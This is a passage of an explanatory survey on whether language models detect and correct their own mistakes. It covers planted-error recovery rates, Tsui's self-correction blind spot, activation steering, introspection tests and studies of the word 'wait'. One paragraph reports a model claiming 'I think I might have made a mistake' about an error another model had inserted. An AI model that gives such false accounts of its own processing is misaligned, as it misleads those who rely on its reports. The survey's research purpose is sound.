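| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| R1 | Yes | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Every model recovered at least sometimes, so the ability doesn't depend on training in long reasoning. But that training may strengthen it, since R1 recovered far more often than any other model. On harder mathematics, the two largest models not advertised as reasoning models came closer to QwQ, solving 52% and 54% of problems after a planted mistake, compared with QwQ's 62%.

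For six of the seven models, it made little difference who had written the text around the mistake. The exception was QwQ, which Silver and colleagues think starts to check its work only when the text is in a familiar style. If so, its trigger depends partly on style.

None of the planted mistakes was the model's own. One model that was not advertised as a reasoning model wrote "I think I might have made a mistake" about a mistake that another model had inserted. The sentence was useful because there was a mistake, but it described the model's own past falsely and would have misled a judge who took it as a report on the model's processing.

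The percentages count right answers, which a model may reach by going back to the problem and starting a fresh calculation, without registering that the altered text was wrong. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted mistakes may be easier to detect than natural ones, since the model would often have been unlikely to write them. A wrong overtime rate also directly contradicts the problem. Their test doesn't cover cases where an entire approach is misguided, which the study of unhelpful thoughts found much harder for models to recover from.

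### Whether the mistake has to be the model's own

If a model tracks its own fallibility, it should matter whether a mistake came from its own processing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes either at the end of the model's own answer, which the model could continue, or in the user's message, which the model replied to. For example, "The answer is 3" might appear as the model's own answer to 1 + 1 or in the user's message.

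Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's own answer ÷ accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

A model that recovers equally well from mistakes in its own answers and from the user's mistakes has a blind spot of 0, and one that recovers only from the user's mistakes has a blind spot of 1. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. These models could correct the mistakes when the user made them, but they usually left the same mistakes uncorrected in their own answers.

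Reasoning models had a much smaller gap between their accuracy after a mistake in the user's message and after the same mistake in their own answer, and the gap was sometimes slightly negative. On primary-school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer 91.6% of the time after a mistake in its own answer and 88.9% of the time after the same mistake in the user's message. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a large gap on trivial questions, scoring 46.2% when the mistake was in its own answer and 90.6% when it was in the user's message.

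Tsui traces the difference to training. The typical example in several ordinary training sets contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets of reasoning written by reasoning models, the median number of such words per example was 30 and 170. Training an ordinary model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the improvement appeared on mathematical tests, so the training probably taught a general habit of correcting errors rather than the knowledge needed for each correction.

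In two of the models, Tsui subtracted the average activations for a mistake in the user's message from those for the same mistake in the model's answer, which gave a direction that separates the two conditions. Shifting the activations towards the "user's message" side made the models correct more of the mistakes in their own answers. When the shift was very strong, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes wrote the marker that opens its own turn before making the correction, as if it were replying to a user.

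Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the mistake from the effect of where it appears, because text in the user's message always comes before a new turn, while text in the model's answer belongs to a turn in progress. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the models defer to their own work. A model may simply have learned that corrections belong in replies.

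The results suggest that reasoning models check their own text much as they would check anyone else's. This is useful, and people do it too when they reread a letter before sending it, but it doesn't require any information about how the text was produced. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Checking a transcript wouldn't meet their standard, because a second model could read the same transcript and find the same false equation. It could still count as self-monitoring under a standard that concerns only whether a system controls its own output.

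Tsui's main test also couldn't have detected fallibility monitoring if the models had it, because it used planted mistakes. When a model makes a mistake itself, its activations at that moment may contain signs of trouble, such as several competing answers. A planted mistake has no such activations behind it, because the model didn't generate it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models can distinguish their own outputs from inserted text, which is another reason not to treat planted mistakes as equivalent to a model's own.

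Tsui also tested natural mistakes, which models had made and failed to correct. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. So the models had the knowledge to catch at least that many of their own mistakes but did not use it. The sample excludes every mistake that a model caught by itself, so it can't show how often models correct themselves or what triggers those corrections.

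Other experiments test confidence through behaviour, without planting a mistake. In one of Ackerman's games, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate, so it scores best by passing on the questions it would get wrong. Even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, some models tended to delegate when they were uncertain, but the correlation was at most about 0.5, and they also relied heavily on the visible signs. In the other game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to pick a different one without seeing the first. Only three models, all made by OpenAI, did this on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments on concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model and ask whether it notices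 anything. After repeating the experiments on a wide range of models, Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, though only the leading companies can examine the most promising models directly. Both kinds of test provide evidence about whether models have information about their own states, but neither shows that this information triggers revisions.

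Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a test in which models have to detect tampering with their internal states. The models couldn't reliably tell such tampering from changes to the input, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual without detecting where it came from. A trigger for revision could likewise respond to anything odd, whether it came from the model's own processing, a planted mistake or a strange question, and still be useful for catching errors.

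### Whether to read the words as thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that we should not read a model's intermediate tokens as thinking. If they are right, "wait, I counted those twice" makes some continuations more likely than others but doesn't record a moment when the model noticed something, and we can't infer how the model works from the text's resemblance to a person's train of thought.

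One of Tsui's results fits this view well. Adding the word "Wait" after a mistaken answer reduced the blind spot of ordinary models by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the planted mistakes. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% with reasoning mode on.

Tsui added "Wait" to every answer, so the model didn't need to detect a mistake before the word appeared. Any detection came afterwards, when the word led the model to look again. A model that wrote "wait" at regular intervals might therefore recover from many mistakes, just as some solvers restart on a fixed schedule without tracking how the search is going. However, all the answers in this test were wrong, so it didn't measure how often the added word would make a model abandon a correct answer. Theron's experiment with stated confidence suggests that this can happen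 often.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, studied when models write the word on their own. They cut a model's reasoning short at successive points, asked for an answer each time, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct one. The probability often rose suddenly instead of gradually. They called the largest rise the probability jump and divided the uses of "wait" into two kinds:

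- **Rethink:** a "wait" before the jump, which usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually".
- **Recall:** a "wait" after the jump, which usually rechecks an answer the model has already settled on.

When a model produces a recall "wait", it already favours the correct answer, so the "wait" is not a response to a mistake in that answer. It may reflect some doubt or a habit of checking before finishing. A rethink "wait" is a better candidate for error detection, but it can also be followed by something like "that's interesting", which builds on the earlier reasoning without withdrawing any of it.

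Hwang and colleagues also compared a model trained on about 1,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with one trained on about 800,000. The first model learned the vocabulary, but its use of words like "wait" matched the points where it became confident of the answer less closely than the second model's did. We would expect roughly this result if a model can learn the word from a few examples but needs many more to learn when to use it. As the researchers acknowledge, the study reports correlations, so it can't show that the word causes the jump in confidence or that a detected error causes the word.

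Even so, the deflationary view doesn't settle what triggers a revision. The word "wait" can carry information about errors whether or not the text around it is thinking. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of starting a paragraph with "wait" was 25.8% in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in reasoning that ended in a right one. Hwang and colleagues also found that patterns in such words correlated strongly with the models' reported confidence. They take this to suggest that a model can assess whether its reasoning is going well, although a model could also base its reported confidence on those same words.

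Hard problems could produce both more uses of "wait" and more wrong answers. Kou and colleagues avoided this confound in their test of OLMo-3 by keeping the problem fixed. The model wrote "wait" much more often after planted errors than after correct steps. A fixed schedule would not produce that difference, so the model's use of "wait" does depend on errors in the text.

The steering experiments remain valid even if Kambhampati and colleagues are right, because they don't assume that a model's words mean what they appear to mean. Ward and colleagues changed the model's activations and measured what it wrote next, so their result would hold even if "wait" were a meaningless symbol that happened to come before a change of approach.

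The objection is stronger against a model's explanations of its own revisions, because an explanation can be accurate without revealing what triggered the revision. To show that a model stopped because it noticed that it had counted the multiples of 15 twice, an experimenter would have to find the internal state that registered the double count, suppress it without changing the text, and see whether the model still stopped to revise.
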